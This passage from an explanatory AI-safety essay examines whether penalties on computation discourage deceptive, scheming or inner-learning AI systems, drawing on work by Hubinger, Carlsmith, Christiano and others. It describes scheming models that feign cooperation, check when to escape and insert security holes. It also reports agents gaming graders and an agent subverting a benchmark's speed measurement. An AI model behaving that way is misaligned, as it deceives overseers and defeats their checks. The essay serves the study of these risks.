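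| Simple deceptive | a very simple objective of its own | why cooperation serves that objective, what training rewards, and how to achieve it | probably shortest | longest |
| Fast deceptive | both objectives and a test for whether training is over | the result of the test, then how to pursue the matching objective | longest | slightly longer than honest |

The fast deceptive program is longer and slower than the honest one, so neither a preference for short programs nor a preference for fast ones would select it. The simple deceptive program could be selected because it may save length by storing a simpler objective, but it then has to spend time rediscovering the training objective on every task. Whether it is selected over the honest program depends on how heavily length is penalized relative to time. Shavit expects that storing a useful fact usually incurs a smaller total penalty than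 finding it again, because a search has to consider several wrong candidates along the way.

That expectation requires a fairly strong penalty on time. Suppose the simple deceptive program is ten bits shorter than the honest one and takes twice as long. Levin's measure adds only one bit for the doubling, so the deceptive program still scores better by nine bits. The honest program would score better only if the deceptive one took more than 1,024 times as long. A loss term that adds a penalty for every step could penalize the extra time much more heavily.

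*Deception?! I ain’t got time for that!* applies the earlier distinction between penalties on maximum and average computation to deception. Suppose the hardest task in training takes 10,000 steps and a typical one takes 2,000. A limit of 10,000 leaves 8,000 spare steps on the typical task, which a program can use for deceptive planning without any penalty. A penalty on the average number of steps would count those 8,000 steps as well.

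Even an average-case penalty only makes deception less likely. If training never finds an equally fast honest program, it may still select a deceptive one. According to the essay, an already deceptive program could also exploit some ways of imposing the penalty. For example, if a network can stop early once it has an answer, the program could delay an essential part of the task until the end to get more time for computation. Checks for deception during training increase the penalty on a deceptive program, because it must use extra computation to pass them.

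### Storing the conclusion

Hubinger replies that a model with memory needn't repeat the reasoning. It can work out once what training rewards, store the answer, and look it up afterward. If the reasoning takes 1,000 steps and each lookup takes one, the model averages 1.1 steps per task over 10,000 tasks. The penalty therefore displaces deception, removing the repeated deliberation but leaving the stored conclusion.

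Shavit accepts much of this where a system has memory that lasts from one training episode to the next. The whole of training then resembles a single long episode, and there may be no effective speed prior. Shavit therefore recommends that developers avoid giving models such memory. But training can also store a conclusion in the weights, without a separate memory bank. The honest program is competitive because storing a fact is assumed to take less computation than deriving it again, and the same assumption applies to a deceptive conclusion. Shavit's fast deceptive program already stores most of what it needs, and it is slower than the honest program only by the time its test takes.

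In the report *Scheming AIs* (2023), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith points out that caching has limits. A stored conclusion takes up room, as a stored goal does, so the time saved is partly offset by added length. Some of the reasoning also can't be stored. "Do well in training" may remain true for a long time, but whether now is a good moment to escape has to be reconsidered as circumstances change. Carlsmith also suggests that once the stored conclusion is producing good behavior, gradient descent might fix it in place and discard the goal from which the model originally derived it, leaving a model that does well out of habit, with no hidden purpose.

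### How large the extra cost is

A scheming model behaves well in training as a way to gain power later. Carlsmith divides the extra reasoning this requires into three parts. The model has to decide to cooperate, and it has to keep checking whether it is time to stop. It may also choose to undermine its overseers in the meantime, for instance by inserting security holes into the code it writes. Deciding to cooperate may be easy. Carlsmith thinks the checking could be much harder where developers monitor a model closely and set traps for it, and compares this with planning a crime in a heavily policed state where the police also control much of what the criminal sees. Active sabotage would take still more reasoning, because the model has to avoid getting caught while it remains under human control.

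Carlsmith attempts a rough estimate for the decision alone. Suppose a network performs somewhat fewer than 10,000 serial steps per input, and the decision to cooperate takes at least ten of them. The decision then uses about 0.1 percent of the computation that could otherwise go into the task. But a scheming model may save space by having a simpler goal. Carlsmith assumes that representing a concept such as honesty takes at most a millionth, or 0.0001 percent, of the parameters of a trillion-parameter model. The share of computation used is then a thousand times the share of parameters saved.

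Carlsmith's best guess is therefore that the extra reasoning outweighs the benefit of a simpler goal. But he also thinks both effects could easily be "in the noise" compared with other choices, such as how much room a model has for written reasoning or how early the developers stop training. The longer a model reasons, the smaller the share of time the extra reasoning takes. Ten steps are less than 0.002 percent of the 570,000 serial steps in the long mathematics answer described earlier. A deliberate penalty could make such differences matter more, but it would have to be sensitive enough to detect them without harming the model's performance on its task too much.

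Direct measurements have only recently begun to appear. *Reasoning-Token Spikes Under Prompted Untruthful Responses in Large Language Models* (Morales, Dominik and colleagues, 2026) tested three reasoning models on 210 multiple-choice questions, instructing each to play a truth-teller, a liar, or someone who answers without regard for the truth. All three models wrote less reasoning as truth-tellers than in either of the other roles. The result for lying fits the claim that deception takes extra computation. The result for indifference fits less well, because the researchers had predicted that this role would need the least reasoning. Some of the extra reasoning may come from following an odd instruction, and a model that had learned to deceive in training might not need that part.

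Less time to think can also produce more deception. *Think Before You Lie* (Yuan, Ghandeharioun and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on dilemmas in which being honest meant losing something, such as a raise they would miss by giving a colleague credit for their work. The models favored the honest option about 80 percent of the time when they had to answer at once, and more often when they reasoned first. The effect generally grew with the length of the reasoning. Rewording the question, sampling another answer or adding noise to the network's internal activity reversed deceptive answers much more often than honest ones. The researchers suggest that reasoning similarly moves a model out of an unstable deceptive answer and into a stable honest one.

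A penalty on written reasoning would remove some of that benefit. But the dilemmas test what a model recommends when it has no plan to protect, so they give little evidence about a model that deceives to keep its objective. For such a model, the main difficulty is still the caching reply, according to which the reasoning that takes the most computation will happen only once, or before the penalty has much effect.

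### Outside the training data

A stored policy is equivalent to a search only as long as the two act alike. Developers can check this during training for the situations it covers, but misaligned goals matter most outside those situations. The strongest challenge to the objection that penalties only move optimization into the policy is that a stored policy, unlike a search, may stop pursuing any goal when its circumstances change.

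Demski concedes that if a system without an explicitly represented goal learns a harmful habit because it happened to work in training, there is little reason to expect its other habits to promote the same outcome. They would if the system had compressed its strategies around a single objective. Demski still wants to guard against misaligned controllers of every kind, but allows that an explicitly represented goal may be the more useful thing to look for.

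Hubinger gives an example of how policies selected for speed can break down. A program is trained to predict the motion of balls bouncing in a box, using data in which the balls collide only with their near neighbors. Checking every pair for collisions would be slow, so a speed prior favors a program that checks only those neighbors. That program works throughout training and fails completely once the balls mix. If a stored policy for pursuing a harmful goal were equally brittle, it would be much less dangerous than the search it replaced. Hubinger adds that more varied training data would reduce the problem, though such data would presumably make the harmful policy less brittle too.

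Some trained agents keep pursuing the wrong thing in new conditions. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) describes an experiment in which an agent earned rewards by visiting colored spheres in the correct order. During training, an expert bot showed it the order, and the agent learned to follow the bot instead of exploring for itself. When the agent was later paired with an "anti-expert" that visited the spheres in a wrong order, it kept following, even though it could observe that it was now receiving negative rewards. Following a partner is a simple enough strategy to carry over to the new conditions. The experiment measured behavior, so it doesn't show whether the agent was searching internally.

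The most worrying case for supporters of a penalty is a system that has an explicit goal and pursues it with little computation. Demski's example is a rocket that represents its target within a model of the world and calculates its course directly, without comparing alternatives. It could steer toward the target from places it had never been, and a limit on processing power wouldn't eliminate it, because it uses none on search. A commenter agreed that such systems are possible but doubted that they would work for complicated tasks. If the rocket also had to choose a good target and evade countermeasures on the way, the commenter would be "somewhat surprised" if the best policy still needed no search.

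## The case that total optimization still falls

A penalty on computation might move some optimization into the trained policy and eliminate the rest. On this view, the optimization that survives is less dangerous than the search it replaces. A toy model from Hubinger and colleagues gives a way to estimate how much optimization would be lost.

They start from the hypothesis that reaching any given level of performance reliably takes some minimum number of bits of optimization, whether from tuning in advance or from search at run time. Suppose an environment has N different instances, each of which needs a completely distinct policy, as unrelated mazes do. The base optimizer has P bits to spend, roughly in proportion to the number of training steps. Building a program that can do x bits of search uses up f(x) of them. The remaining P − f(x) bits go into tuning, which the base optimizer has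 to divide among all N instances, whereas the program can apply all x bits of its search to whichever instance it faces. Each instance therefore receives:

bits per instance = (P − f(x)) / N + x

The base optimizer selects the x that maximizes this sum. As N grows, the tuning term shrinks while x keeps its full value, so varied environments favor search. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of evolution, which had to spread its tuning over so many situations that plants' policies stayed very simple, while animals with nervous systems could add optimization of their own.

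The model makes what the paper calls "many questionable simplifying assumptions". It treats f(x) as independent of N, on the grounds that a search algorithm looks much the same in any environment. It also needs a ceiling on x, because a learned program has limited computing power. N is vague, since instances can share broad features but differ randomly in their details.

### Adding a penalty to the model

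The 2019 paper doesn't put numbers into the formula or include a penalty. The following extension adds both, with figures chosen only for illustration. Suppose P is 1,000 bits, N is 100, f(x) is 20x, and x is at most 20. Each bit of search then uses 20 bits of training effort, which would otherwise give every instance 20/100 = 0.2 bits of tuning. The net gain is 0.8 bits per instance, so without a penalty the base optimizer builds all 20 bits of search. That uses 400 bits of training effort and leaves 600 for tuning, or 6 per instance, for a total of 26 bits per instance.

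Getting x bits from a plain search means examining 2^x candidates, so 20 bits takes about a million. Now charge 0.01 for each candidate. The base optimizer maximizes:

(1,000 − 20x) / 100 + x − 0.01 × 2^x

The charge doubles with each added bit of search. More search stops being worthwhile when the marginal charge, 0.01 × ln 2 × 2^x, reaches 0.8, at about 115 candidates, or 6.85 bits.

| | No penalty | Penalty | Penalty, larger training budget |
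|---|---|---|---|
| Training budget P | 1,000 | 1,000 | about 2,050 |
| Candidates examined | about 1,050,000 | about 115 | about 115 |
| Search, bits | 20 | 6.85 | 6.85 |
| Tuning per instance, bits | 6 | 8.63 | about 19.1 |
| Total, bits | 26 | about 15.5 | about 26 |

The penalty removes 13.15 bits of search, and one fifth of that (20/N), or 2.63 bits, reappears as tuning. The other four fifths do not reappear, because effort that would have built one reusable search now has to cover N = 100 unrelated instances.

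The direction of the result doesn't depend on these figures. Without a penalty, the base optimizer already chooses the split with the largest total, so a penalty that changes the split can't raise the total. But this holds only for a fixed training budget. The best x doesn't depend on P, so any additional budget goes entirely into tuning, and slightly more than doubling P restores the original 26 bits.

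The form of the penalty also matters. With a penalty per candidate, making the penalty ten times as heavy removes only another 3.3 bits of search. Under Levin's measure, which counts the logarithm of running time, each bit of search would instead add the same penalty. In this model, a penalty below 0.8 per bit would then leave the whole search in place, while one above 0.8 would eliminate it and lower the total to 10 bits.

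### When tasks resemble one another

The assumption that instances have nothing in common makes the loss look as large as possible. In the toy maze, taking the branch that points toward the exit works in many mazes, so the bits used to learn that rule apply to all of those mazes. Shared structure therefore has the same effect as a smaller N.

Suppose the 100 instances fall into 25 families and one policy serves each family, so the effective N is 25. Each bit of search given up then returns 20/25 = 0.8 bits of tuning. Without a penalty, each instance receives 24 bits of tuning and 20 of search, or 44 in total. With the same penalty as before, search falls to 4.85 bits but tuning rises to 36.1, so the total is still 41. The penalty removes three quarters of the search but only 7 percent of the total optimization. At an effective N of 20, tuning would replace all the lost search, and below that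 the base optimizer wouldn't build any search even without a penalty.

Amortized optimization works because many practical problems share a lot of structure. In Amos's example of a network that models images of handwritten digits, a learned mapping solves a batch of 1,024 problems in 0.4 milliseconds, while solving them from scratch to the same quality takes 8 seconds. According to Amos, such mappings work best when solutions are predictable and the range of problems isn't too large. Those conditions fit a narrow system better than a general assistant. Similarly, Hubinger and colleagues suggest restricting AI systems to narrow tasks because training on a narrow task is less likely to produce a search. The effective N for a general assistant is unknown, so the model predicts that some optimization disappears but not how much.

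The formula also adds bits of tuning to bits of search as if they were the same unit. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives reason to doubt that they are. It describes experiments that optimized language models against a reward model, a network that scores answers in place of a human judge, using two methods. Reinforcement learning adjusted the language model's weights in advance. Best-of-n sampling left the weights unchanged, generated n answers at run time and returned the highest-scoring one.

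For each method, Gao and colleagues used KL divergence, an information measure, to track how far the distribution of answers moved from its starting point. Choosing the best of 60,000 answers moves it by about 10 natural units, or 14 bits. Reinforcement learning had to move it much further for the same improvement, and they concluded that KL divergence shouldn't be used to compare amounts of optimization across methods. If one bit of tuning produces less improvement than one bit of search, even the fifth that returned in the first example overstates how much optimization survives. The toy model's one-to-one rate is a worse guide than direct measurements of how much training computation replaces a given amount of run-time computation.

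### Why fewer bits might be safer

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) discusses proposals to limit optimization as a defense against specification gaming, in which a system scores highly by doing something its designers didn't intend. The intuition, which is unrelated to learned search, is that finding a loophole takes more optimization than finding the intended behavior.

One such design is the quantilizer, from a paper by Jessica Taylor announced in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *New paper* (2015). A maximizer takes the action with the highest score. A quantilizer starts with a base distribution over actions, such as a record of what people do, and picks at random from the top-scoring fraction q of it. It can't pick any action more than 1/q times as often as the base distribution does, so b bits of selection (q = 2^-b) make a harmful action at most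 2^b times as likely.

Best-of-n sampling has a similar limit. It can make an answer at most n times as likely, because the answer can win only if it is among the n samples. Suppose a trained policy proposes a catastrophic plan once in a billion attempts. Searching a million proposals could raise the chance of choosing that plan to about one in a thousand, while searching 115 could raise it only to about one in nine million. But this limit applies to a single choice. If an agent picks from 115 proposals at each of ten steps, the limit for the whole sequence is a factor of 115^10, which is more than 10^20 and too large to rule out anything in practice. The limit is also relative to the policy, so a smaller search offers less protection if displaced optimization makes the policy propose the plan more often.

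Gao and colleagues measured the effect of stronger selection by using a large reward model as a stand-in for true human preferences and training smaller reward models to imitate it. As they optimized against an imitation, the true score first rose and then fell. For best-of-n, the gain in true score fits the formula d(α − βd), where d is the square root of the KL divergence and α and β are constants fitted to the data. The gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and falls to zero at d = α/β.

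Removing bits therefore helps only when the system is past the peak, and otherwise makes it worse at its job. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) argues that nobody can locate the peak in advance, because nobody can write the true goal down mathematically, and concludes that optimization needs a principled limit. But not knowing where the peak is also makes it hard to choose that limit. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* warns that a naive version of such a limit might leave agents unable to plan for the long term, and notes that developers have tried few of these designs in frontier systems.

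### Direct and amortized optimizers

A smaller total would be less reassuring if tuned bits were as dangerous as searched ones, but Millidge (2022) argued in *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization* that they probably aren't. In his terms, a direct optimizer searches at run time, while an amortized optimizer applies a learned mapping. With unlimited computation, a direct optimizer finds the best solution to the problem, whatever it is, while an amortized optimizer only gets better at matching the distribution of solutions in its data. A chess program that searches needs only the rules and enough computation to become arbitrarily strong, whereas an amortized player has to see millions of games.

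More computation can take a direct optimizer arbitrarily far from its past behavior, but what an amortized optimizer does in a new situation depends on its data and on how well the network generalizes from them. Millidge doubts that current networks generalize accurately very far from their data. His example is asking a language model for a textbook from 2100 that solves AI alignment. No such book is in the training data, so a better model would produce a more faithful version of what people today imagine the book would contain.

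Millidge also expects an amortized system's returns on additional computation to diminish along a predictable curve. Sudden jumps in ability would then be less likely, and developers could, at least in theory, work out how the system would behave in unfamiliar situations before releasing it. A commenter questioned this last step because the known curves describe performance on data like the training data, and nobody can list all the unfamiliar situations a system might meet.

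Vendrov's suspicion that search is more brittle than control at equal ability also supports this case. In *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search*, he inferred from it that an agent trained from end to end by gradient descent might be safer than a tool that writes programs on request, because the tool would share human programmers' bias toward explicit search for simple, brittle objectives. Safety researchers often hold the opposite view. Vendrov offered the brittleness claim as an intuition, with no experiment to support it. He also acknowledged that the difference fades at high levels of ability, since a perfectly efficient search would never consider a bad action and would amount to optimal control.

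### Dangerous training data

Millidge's argument depends on the training data giving little weight to unsafe outcomes. If the data does so, fitting it better makes the system safer, and the main remaining risk is faulty generalization. One commenter replied that this doesn't fix anything, because every problem is "just" a data problem. The commenter's example was a dataset showing exactly how a superintelligent system should solve alignment, which developers could train a model to copy.

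Reinforcement learning makes the condition harder to meet, because the system generates much of its own data by trying things. Another commenter pointed out that developers would use extra computation to run more trials, so the unwanted solutions a planner might find would eventually appear in the data too. Removing them from the data could be as hard as removing them from a planner's search.

In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) tested the effects of training and run-time reasoning separately. They built eight settings in which a model could score well by doing something unintended. In one, the model had to complete a set of tasks, but the file describing one of them was empty, and the automatic grader checked only that every answer was present and in the right format. A model gamed this setting if it made up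 an answer without saying the description was missing.

In four pairs of models compared before and after reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks, the training raised the rate of gaming by between 32 and 170 percent. In the coding settings, which most resembled the training, the average increase was 301 percent, compared with 43 percent elsewhere. Changing the amount of reasoning at run time had a weaker effect. All six models gamed more at high effort than at low effort, but the error bars overlapped for three of them, and every model had at least one setting in which more reasoning reduced gaming. The two Claude models gamed at least as much with reasoning turned off as at any other reasoning level.

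These results count against the idea that tuned behavior is safer. A penalty on run-time reasoning would have addressed the weaker influence. The stronger one was training, which is where displaced optimization goes. However, the comparison is confounded, because reinforcement learning also teaches a model to use its reasoning better, and some of the untrained models gamed less only because they couldn't get far enough in the task to try.

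### Hybrid systems

In practice, systems usually combine search and tuning. Millidge thought the most likely design for advanced AI was a mostly amortized hybrid, because amortization saves so much computation. People also seem to work this way, relying on habit in familiar tasks and planning when a task is new and they have the energy. Go programs that guide a tree search with learned heuristics are hybrids, and so is the penalized system in the toy model, with 6.85 bits of search and 8.63 bits of tuning.

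Whether a hybrid keeps the safety advantages of an amortized system depends on which part controls the other. A commenter on Millidge's essay worried about a planner that uses a language model to suggest a few abstract strategies, predicts where each would lead, picks one, and then repeats the process for tactics and for individual moves. If it considers ten options at each of three levels, it examines 30 candidates but chooses among 1,000 combinations. In the toy model, the penalty would be 10 for a plain search and 0.3 for this planner. Assuming that the computation needed for search grows as 2^x therefore overstates how much search a penalty would remove from a well-organized hybrid. In a related objection, a commenter on *Beren's "Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimisation"*, a summary of Millidge's essay, cited MuZero, a game-playing program that plans with learned components, and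 called amortization just one tool for steering toward outcomes.

Today's AI agents are looser hybrids, in which a trained model works through many steps, trying things and observing the results. *InferenceBench* (2026) tests such agents on making a language model run faster, with a score that has no upper limit. An agent based on GPT-5.3 Codex submitted a server that reported an output of 118 million tokens per second. The run's records indicate that the agent had subverted the measurement without making the model any faster. The server also passed the accuracy check with 122 correct answers out of 500, the fewest that could meet the threshold of 121.6.

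An impossible speed isn't enough to show that the agent was optimizing directly. People expect such extreme results from a direct optimizer, but the agent could equally have learned to tamper with tests during training, in which case its run-time search contributed little.

### Search inside an amortized network

Millidge tentatively suggested in a postscript that a network trained as an amortized optimizer can also contain a direct optimizer. A commenter on the later summary said this sounds almost exactly like a mesa-optimizer. If a network did contain one, developers would overestimate the system's safety and underestimate how well it generalizes.

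Millidge expected the architecture to be the main obstacle, because a single pass through a fixed number of layers leaves little room for the repetition and branching that search usually needs. But he cited findings that language models can learn to solve arbitrary linear regression problems from examples in their input, perhaps by running something like gradient descent internally. He also thought a search might form across several passes if the network had a scratch pad, which reasoning models now have. Commenters also disagreed about the single pass. One wasn't confident in ruling out a direct optimizer in a network without repetition, while another argued that heuristics learned at sufficient scale could look goal-directed without any search.

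This limits what Millidge's distinction can prove about penalties. Amortized systems have the safety properties he describes only if they contain no powerful search, and training alone doesn't ensure that. A penalty on computation is one way to make such a search less likely. The distinction is therefore a reason to want a penalty to work, but it doesn't show that a search would be safe if it used little enough computation to survive the penalty.

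### Safety and competitiveness

In *Musings on the Speed Prior*, Hubinger was skeptical that a preference for speed could solve safety problems by itself, but thought that moving in that direction would probably increase safety on balance. He also saw a reasonable chance that it would make systems less competitive. If it did, he was very unsure whether favoring speed would be the right use of an "alignment tax", the performance or money that developers give up for safety.

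The human brain is some evidence that the loss of ability needn't be severe. It has a lot of quickly accessible memory but does serial computation slowly, so it relies more on stored answers than on long calculations, and it still handles complex tasks. Hubinger cautioned that nobody knows how much of its success comes from this feature.

Evidence from neural networks is less encouraging. As a network gets larger, its performance on new data often improves, then deteriorates until the network is just large enough to fit its training data perfectly, then improves again. This pattern is called double descent. If size is a fair proxy for running time, the fastest network that fits the training data performs worst on new data. Hubinger responded by proposing a penalty on depth instead, since networks with very different ratios of width to depth perform about equally well. A commenter objected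 that double-descent experiments vary width, which barely changes how fast a network runs, so they may provide little evidence about speed.

A parallel search adds little depth, as in the toy maze, so penalizing depth does less than the other penalties to discourage it. This may also be why penalizing depth reduces a network's ability the least.

A stricter penalty would reduce ability further, and competition would push developers to recover it. In the toy model, a larger training budget restored the total but left about 19 of the 26 bits in the tuned policy, so any gain in safety would depend entirely on bits from tuning being less dangerous than bits from search.

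## The case that a penalty leaves an inner learner untouched

The searches discussed so far compare actions, such as routes through a maze. A network could also search over whole policies and run the one it picks. Such a network is an inner learner, because while in use it does roughly what gradient descent did to produce it. A penalty on computation applies to every step the inner learner takes, but it may have very little influence over which policy the learner picks. Optimization would then have moved into the model, to a process that selects policies by a standard the designers didn't choose.

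### Christiano's question

The argument goes back to a question the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano posed in 2018. Suppose someone searches for an algorithm that has made good predictions in the past and relies on it for future ones. The search might return what he called a "daemon", an agent with its own goals that predicts well only because it has realized that good predictors survive. Under different conditions, it might make whatever predictions help it reach those goals. Christiano was fairly convinced that selecting for short programs has this problem, which he attributed to "too much compute". He suspected that selecting only for efficiency does not. To turn this into a question that a proof might settle, he asked whether the smallest Boolean circuit that solves a problem can be a daemon.

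He had reason to expect the answer to be no, because a smaller circuit could skip the daemon's reasoning about whether to predict well and always predict well. Turning this into a proof is difficult, partly because nobody has a precise definition of a daemon. The daemon's parts might also be so entangled, or even cryptographically scrambled, that no efficient procedure could extract the smaller circuit. A commenter pointed out that the claim only requires the smaller circuit to exist, whether or not anyone can find it.

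In several proposed counterexamples, the problem came more from the task than from the selection for size. One commenter imagined a minimal circuit that spreads its genes as well as a human does. To save computation, it would probably aim directly at subgoals such as eating tasty food, and it would keep pursuing them in an environment where they no longer helped. Christiano accepted the point. Kosoy's example was a circuit that learns to predict an opponent's moves in a series of games, and so has to contain something like the opponent. If the opponent plans to exploit the other player in later games, the circuit contains an agent with the same plan. Christiano later sharpened his question to ask whether the search for minimal circuits can itself cause deceptive behavior or is always an "innocent bystander".

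### One learner for a thousand builders

With Christiano's guidance, Hubinger offered an answer in *Are minimal circuits deceptive?* (2019). His argument combines many tasks into one, and a variation on the toy maze illustrates it.

Suppose 1,000 builders design mazes, and each follows their own rule for hiding the exit. Each task consists of a few solved mazes and a new one, all by the same builder. One network stores a separate rule for each builder. Another tries many rules on the solved mazes, keeps one that fits, and applies it to the new maze. The second network is an inner learner. Assume it is also the smaller circuit, because it needs only one learning procedure for all the builders.

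One builder hangs a red sign over the exit in every solved maze but over a dead end in the new ones. "Follow the red sign" fits the solved mazes and is easy to find, so the learner picks it and walks into the dead end. It still solves the other 999 builders' mazes, for an average of 99.9 percent. If the designers require only that average, and no smaller circuit achieves it, then the smallest acceptable circuit follows red signs in some of its mazes. The penalty on size doesn't discourage the bad rule, because the circuit needs gates for trying out rules whichever one it chooses.

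### The reduction step by step

Hubinger describes each task as a Markov decision process, a standard model of acting over time that specifies the possible states, the available actions, the probability of each starting state, how actions change the state, and the reward for each action. The value V_T(π) is policy π's expected total reward on task T. A predicate C(π, x) is true if the policy behaves deceptively in state x, and a policy counts as deceptive on a task if C is true in at least one of the task's states. Hubinger uses "deceptive" broadly, for any policy that generalizes so badly that it fails in a harmful way.

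The argument then has six steps:

1. Take a family of N tasks and a required average value B. Let π_learn be the smallest circuit whose average value over the family is at least B. Assume that it works by searching for a good policy and then running it.
2. Assume that the family contains one task, T_bad, on which the policy it finds is deceptive.
3. Combine the family into a single large task T*. Its states are all the states of the N tasks, labeled so that none overlap. Each state keeps its original actions and rewards, and no action leads from one original task to another. Each of the N tasks has a 1/N chance of supplying the starting state.
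4. A policy's value on T* is therefore its average value over the family: V_T*(π) = (1/N) × the sum of V_T(π) over all N tasks.
5. Requiring a value of at least B on T* is thus the same as requiring an average of at least B over the family. Exactly the same circuits qualify, so the smallest one is again π_learn.
6. The states of T_bad are among the states of T*, and π_learn is deceptive in at least one of them. The smallest circuit for the single task T* is therefore deceptive.

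If both assumptions hold, this contradicts the hope that minimal circuits are always safe and the 2019 conjecture that the smallest circuit for a problem can't be a mesa-optimizer. Hubinger concludes that minimal circuits can be safe only if fast ways of training a model are safe. He also cautions that the argument doesn't straightforwardly apply to real machine-learning systems.

In the proof, the harm comes from the policy that the inner learner finds. The learner may be searching for a policy that solves the assigned task, as its designers would want. Hubinger and colleagues had described a different danger, in which the mesa-optimizer itself has the wrong objective.

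### What the proof assumes

The substance of the proof is in the first two steps, and steps 3 to 6 are routine. A commenter noted that the proof uses no property of deception. Any other predicate, such as "follows red signs" in the maze example, could replace C. The proof needs only a minimal circuit that solves a family of tasks and has the property on one of them. It does not use the assumption that π_learn searches.

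The commenter concluded that Hubinger had shown two open problems to be equivalent. If the minimal circuit for some family of tasks is deceptive on one of them, then the minimal circuit for some single task is deceptive. The converse is trivial, since a single task is a family of one. Hubinger agreed that the proof could be more general, but said the account of search makes its assumptions plausible. The proof therefore can't settle Christiano's question on its own. Someone who doubts that a minimal circuit would learn at run time can accept every step after the first and still reject the conclusion.

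Hubinger argues for the first assumption on the grounds that some tasks are explicitly about learning, such as "classify this image according to this training data". People solve such tasks by training a model, and he thinks it quite plausible that this is also the fastest way. Critics reply that a lookup table would be faster than any learner.

Inner learners certainly exist. *Causal Reasoning from Meta-reinforcement Learning* (2019) explains how reinforcement learning can train a recurrent network on a broad range of problems that each require learning. The network then implements its own learning algorithm in its internal activity and continues to learn even after its weights are frozen. According to the paper, this inner algorithm can have very different properties from the outer one that trained it. Researchers chose these problems so that a learner would form, but Hubinger also cites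 an argument by Ortega and colleagues that such learning can arise spontaneously when a model of limited capacity predicts data from a single source. A commenter objected that their proof doesn't concern search inside the model. Hubinger agreed about the proof, but thought their broader point still applied because a learning algorithm is a kind of search.

More recently, *Institutional AI* (2026) argues that varied training environments favor compact algorithms with an internal search, because encoding the policies directly would take exponentially more parameters. Since this argument is about length, it supports the first assumption for a penalty on circuit size, which includes a penalty on length, but gives much less support for a penalty on time alone. The existence of inner learners also doesn't establish that any of them is the *smallest* circuit for its tasks, which the proof requires.

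### A fast search need not find a fast program

The second assumption is that the inner learner sometimes picks a harmful policy even though the learner itself was selected under a heavy penalty on computation. This happens because the quickest way to search for an algorithm doesn't usually find the fastest one. James Lucassen, who worked on this problem in 2022 under Hubinger's mentorship, compared it to leaving a house in a hurry. The person starts moving at once, because planning the ideal path around every corner would take more time than it could save.

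Lucassen breaks down the running time of an inner learner roughly as follows:

total time = n × (m + f + l) + f*

Here n is the number of candidate programs, m is the time to generate each one, f is the time to run it, l is the time to score it, and f* is the time to run the winner on the actual task. If, for example, there are 1,000 candidates and each takes 10 steps to generate, 100 to run and 10 to score, the search takes 120,000 steps. If the winner also takes 100 steps to run on the actual task, that run is less than 0.1% of the total.

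Suppose that examining another 1,000 candidates would find a winner that takes only 50 steps. The extra search would take 120,000 steps and save 50 each time the learner used the new winner, so a penalty on total time favors stopping early unless the learner would use that winner at least 2,400 times before it had to learn again. An inner learner that keeps its policies for a long time is therefore under more pressure to find fast ones than one that starts over on every task.

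*Musings on the Speed Prior* adds that a fast search will favor whichever algorithms are easiest to reach, which are likely to be simple. Christiano had argued that the simplest program for a complex task is likely to be a powerful optimizer with a very simple objective. Few simple objectives match what designers want, and many such optimizers would benefit from performing well in training so that training selects them. A speed penalty on the outer learner could therefore produce a strong preference for simplicity in the inner one, which is the preference the penalty was meant to correct.

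The forwarding problem is the difficulty of designing a penalty that avoids this. Such a penalty would have to select an inner learner that applies the same penalty to the programs it considers. Hubinger asks more generally which training processes produce models that would use the same training process themselves. Mathematically, this is a search for a fixed point, a preference that stays the same from one level to the next.

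*Musings on the Speed Prior* also replies that the problem may not be unique to speed priors. The simplest search algorithm need not measure simplicity as the original preference did, so a preference for short programs can also change between the original search and the inner one. This is a good reason not to turn to a simplicity prior for safety, but it doesn't solve the problem with speed priors.

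### How a weak penalty hands work to an inner search

Christiano has also shown, with simple arithmetic, how the strength of a penalty can determine whether an inner search appears. Suppose the designers want a program M that passes some test, and the test takes far fewer bits to describe than M. If they look for the shortest program that passes within a generous time limit, they may get one that searches for the shortest program that passes within a smaller time limit, then runs the program it finds. This search program is shorter than M because it contains a description of the test instead of M itself.

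In his example, M is 1,000 bits long and runs for 2^2000 steps. No real computer could run for that long, but with numbers this large we can ignore the length of the test. A weak penalty that adds one bit for every fourfold increase in running time, or half a bit for every doubling, gives M a total of 1,000 + 2,000/2 = 2,000 bits. An inner search that follows the ordinary speed prior can find and run M in about 2^3000 steps, since there are 2^1000 programs of M's length and each may need 2^2000 steps. The search's total is about 3,000/2 = 1,500 bits plus the few needed to describe it. This is lower than M's total, so the weak penalty selects the search, which weighs time twice as heavily as the penalty does.

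The ordinary speed prior adds a full bit for every doubling of running time, as in Levin's measure. Each additional bit of program length doubles the number of candidates that a brute-force search has to try, and so doubles its running time. The search therefore saves one bit in length but adds one bit for time. M and the search both come to 3,000 bits before the search's description of the test is counted, so the search loses.

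That balance depends on the search being brute force. Christiano considers a better method that can fill in a 1,000-bit program in only 2^500 steps of local search, which improves a candidate through small changes. If each of those search steps requires running a program for 2^2000 steps, the whole search takes 2^2500 steps. The table shows the three options under three penalties, leaving out the short description that each search needs.

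| Penalty for each doubling of running time | Program M | Brute-force search for M | Local search for M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half a bit | 2,000 | 1,500 | 1,250 |
| One bit (ordinary speed prior) | 3,000 | 3,000 | 2,500 |
| Two bits | 5,000 | 6,000 | 5,000 |

The ordinary speed prior stops delegation to brute force but not to local search, which beats M by 500 bits. Local search loses its advantage only when the penalty reaches two bits per doubling of running time. Christiano concludes that the best available search algorithms determine the minimum weight a penalty must give to time. A penalty below that minimum selects an inner search that weighs time more heavily than the penalty does.

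Delegation makes the final selection more sensitive to speed in Christiano's example, but this is compatible with Hubinger's concern. The example has only one program to find, whereas Hubinger's proof relies on a varied family of tasks. Storing a separate 1,000-bit program for each of 1,000 unrelated tasks takes a million bits, while a single search procedure can find whichever one is needed. At two bits per doubling, brute force totals about 6,000 bits, compared with 1,004,000 for the stored programs. The penalty would have to be about 1,000 bits per doubling to make storage competitive. With a varied enough set of tasks, then, even a penalty far stronger than the speed prior's can favor an inner learner, and this arithmetic doesn't ensure that the learner will weigh time as heavily as the penalty does.

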